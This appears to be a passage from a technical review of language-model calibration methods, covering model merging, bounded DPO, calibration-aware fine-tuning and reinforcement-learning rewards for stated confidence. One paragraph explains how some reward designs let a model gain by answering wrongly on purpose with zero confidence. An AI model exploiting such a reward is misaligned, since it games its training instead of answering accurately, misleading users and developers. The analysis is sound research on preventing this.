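Merging also weakens safety training. In Gemma 3 12B, moving the tuned model a tenth of the way back to the base model removed about two thirds of the safety gain from tuning. Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this, since every merge scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on the toxicity test and the base model scored 60.3. These differences are small, but the tuned model scored 82.8, and even the merge at λ =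 0.9 showed no sign of that advantage. Users should repeat the safety tests on any merged model before releasing it.

Hu and colleagues did not report scores for temperature scaling on the same models. They correctly point out that it needs labelled data for each task and cannot raise accuracy, but it has no other disadvantage for a user who only wants calibrated confidence on one task.

### Changing the tuning objective

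A developer can try to prevent the damage during preference tuning. DPO's loss, −ln σ(*z*), keeps falling however far training widens the gap *z* between the preferred and rejected responses. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on the gap:

−ln σ(min(*z*, *M*)).

Once *z* reaches *M*, a larger gap no longer lowers the loss, so the pair stops affecting the model. They set *M* to 3.8 when the original model is certain what to write, and lower when it is unsure. In practice, *M* changes little. With the average uncertainty they report for Qwen3-8B and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, their formula gives about 3.3.

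They compared the two objectives on Mistral-7B over repeated passes through the preference data, counting wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence.

| Passes | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, bounded | ECE, DPO | ECE, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 |

The published reduction of up to 35% is the difference after eight passes. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4%, and it ranged from 2.4% to 10.8% across the four starting models that Huang and colleagues tried. A developer who stopped standard DPO after one pass would get almost as few confident errors as the bounded version has after eight, and a lower ECE. The ceiling is therefore better understood as protection against overtraining than as a way to restore calibration. It did preserve accuracy, which was still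 47.6% after eight passes but fell with standard DPO. The bounded version also scored 2 points higher on GSM8K, but Huang and colleagues measured only accuracy there.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains a preference-tuned model further with a loss that includes calibration as well as correct answers. Xiao and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, proposed it in 2025. Jin and colleagues retested it on their four models with disappointing results. After training on Alpaca, ECE on the multiple-choice test fell substantially only for Mistral-7B, from 0.335 to 0.204, and tripled for Vicuna-7B, from 0.058 to 0.175. Training on matching questions raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points but left ECE near 0.24 for every model. The retest was used to promote a newer method, but four of its authors also worked on the original, so they presumably knew how to run it.

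The newer method alternates between training the model to answer correctly and adjusting the loss so that the model spreads its probability over more options. After training on Alpaca, expected calibration error (ECE) fell on all four models, and Mistral-7B's dropped from 0.335 to 0.082. But Mistral's accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%, and its results varied between training runs. On questions about single facts, the average calibration error fell less, from 0.085 to 0.067.

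Training that spreads probability always pushes towards lower confidence, which helps only if the model is overconfident. It could make calibration worse on problems like those in GSM8K, where Nakkiran and colleagues found instruct models underconfident after a chain of thought.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

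*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, and that maximum is *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has a maximum expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, so the model does best by choosing the likelier answer and stating its actual probability of being correct.

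Other reward combinations can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the reward scored only the confidence, an answer with an accurate 60% confidence would average −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Adding a correctness reward to a logarithmic confidence score does not fix this, because the 60% answer then averages −0.07, still below 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out general conditions under which a model cannot gain from answering wrongly on purpose.

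Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and, separately, on mathematics. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each HotpotQA question. For some questions, they left out one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so that low confidence was sometimes appropriate.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
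| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| RLVR plus a second model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

This is the best evidence that training can restore calibration on multi-step answers without much loss of accuracy. The reward mattered more than the prompt, since asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The main drawback is longer responses, which grew from 92 tokens to 249 on HotpotQA. Skipping the analysis cut them to 113 tokens and still gave an ECE of 0.09.

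Calibration carried over only partly to other tasks. The model trained on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21 on six other datasets, compared with 0.46 after RLVR and 0.40 for the base model. On mathematics, the second model was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A developer who is able to run two models may prefer this option.

Gains were smaller in later tests on Qwen3-8B. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, the reward lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.199 to 0.159 and accuracy from 70.6% to 68.2%, differences not much larger than the variation between training runs. The effects were clearer when the model was trained on code and tested on mathematics, with ECE falling from 0.335 to 0.170 and accuracy falling by 5 points.

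Wang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can produce weak results because it can reward only what the model samples. A model that almost never outputs "30%" gets little chance to learn when 30% would be right. During their training run, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its usual high scores to match its average accuracy without learning which answers warranted high confidence. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on Minerva than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that training the same model on the same problem set raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.83, so this failure probably depends on the training settings.

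Wang and colleagues add a supervised stage before reinforcement learning to improve calibration. They sample 50 responses to each problem and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the response's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, a right response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. They balance the data so that every target appears equally often. Wrong responses train only the confidence score, so the model doesn't learn to imitate faulty reasoning. Across 16 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning, this stage improved calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

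*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* presents CREDO, a method that reserves one token for high confidence and one for low. It calculates the model's confidence from their relative probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write a number. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly instead of depending on the model to sample a better number. In one training run, the model reached 75.3% accuracy on mathematics with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. Users need access to output probabilities to read the score, so they would not see it in an ordinary chat window.

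All these methods give one confidence score for the whole answer, which doesn't tell a user which step to check. *RL-ARC* (2026) partly addresses this by training the model to state its confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. That could help expose a right answer reached by faulty steps, which a reward based only on the final answer treats as a success.
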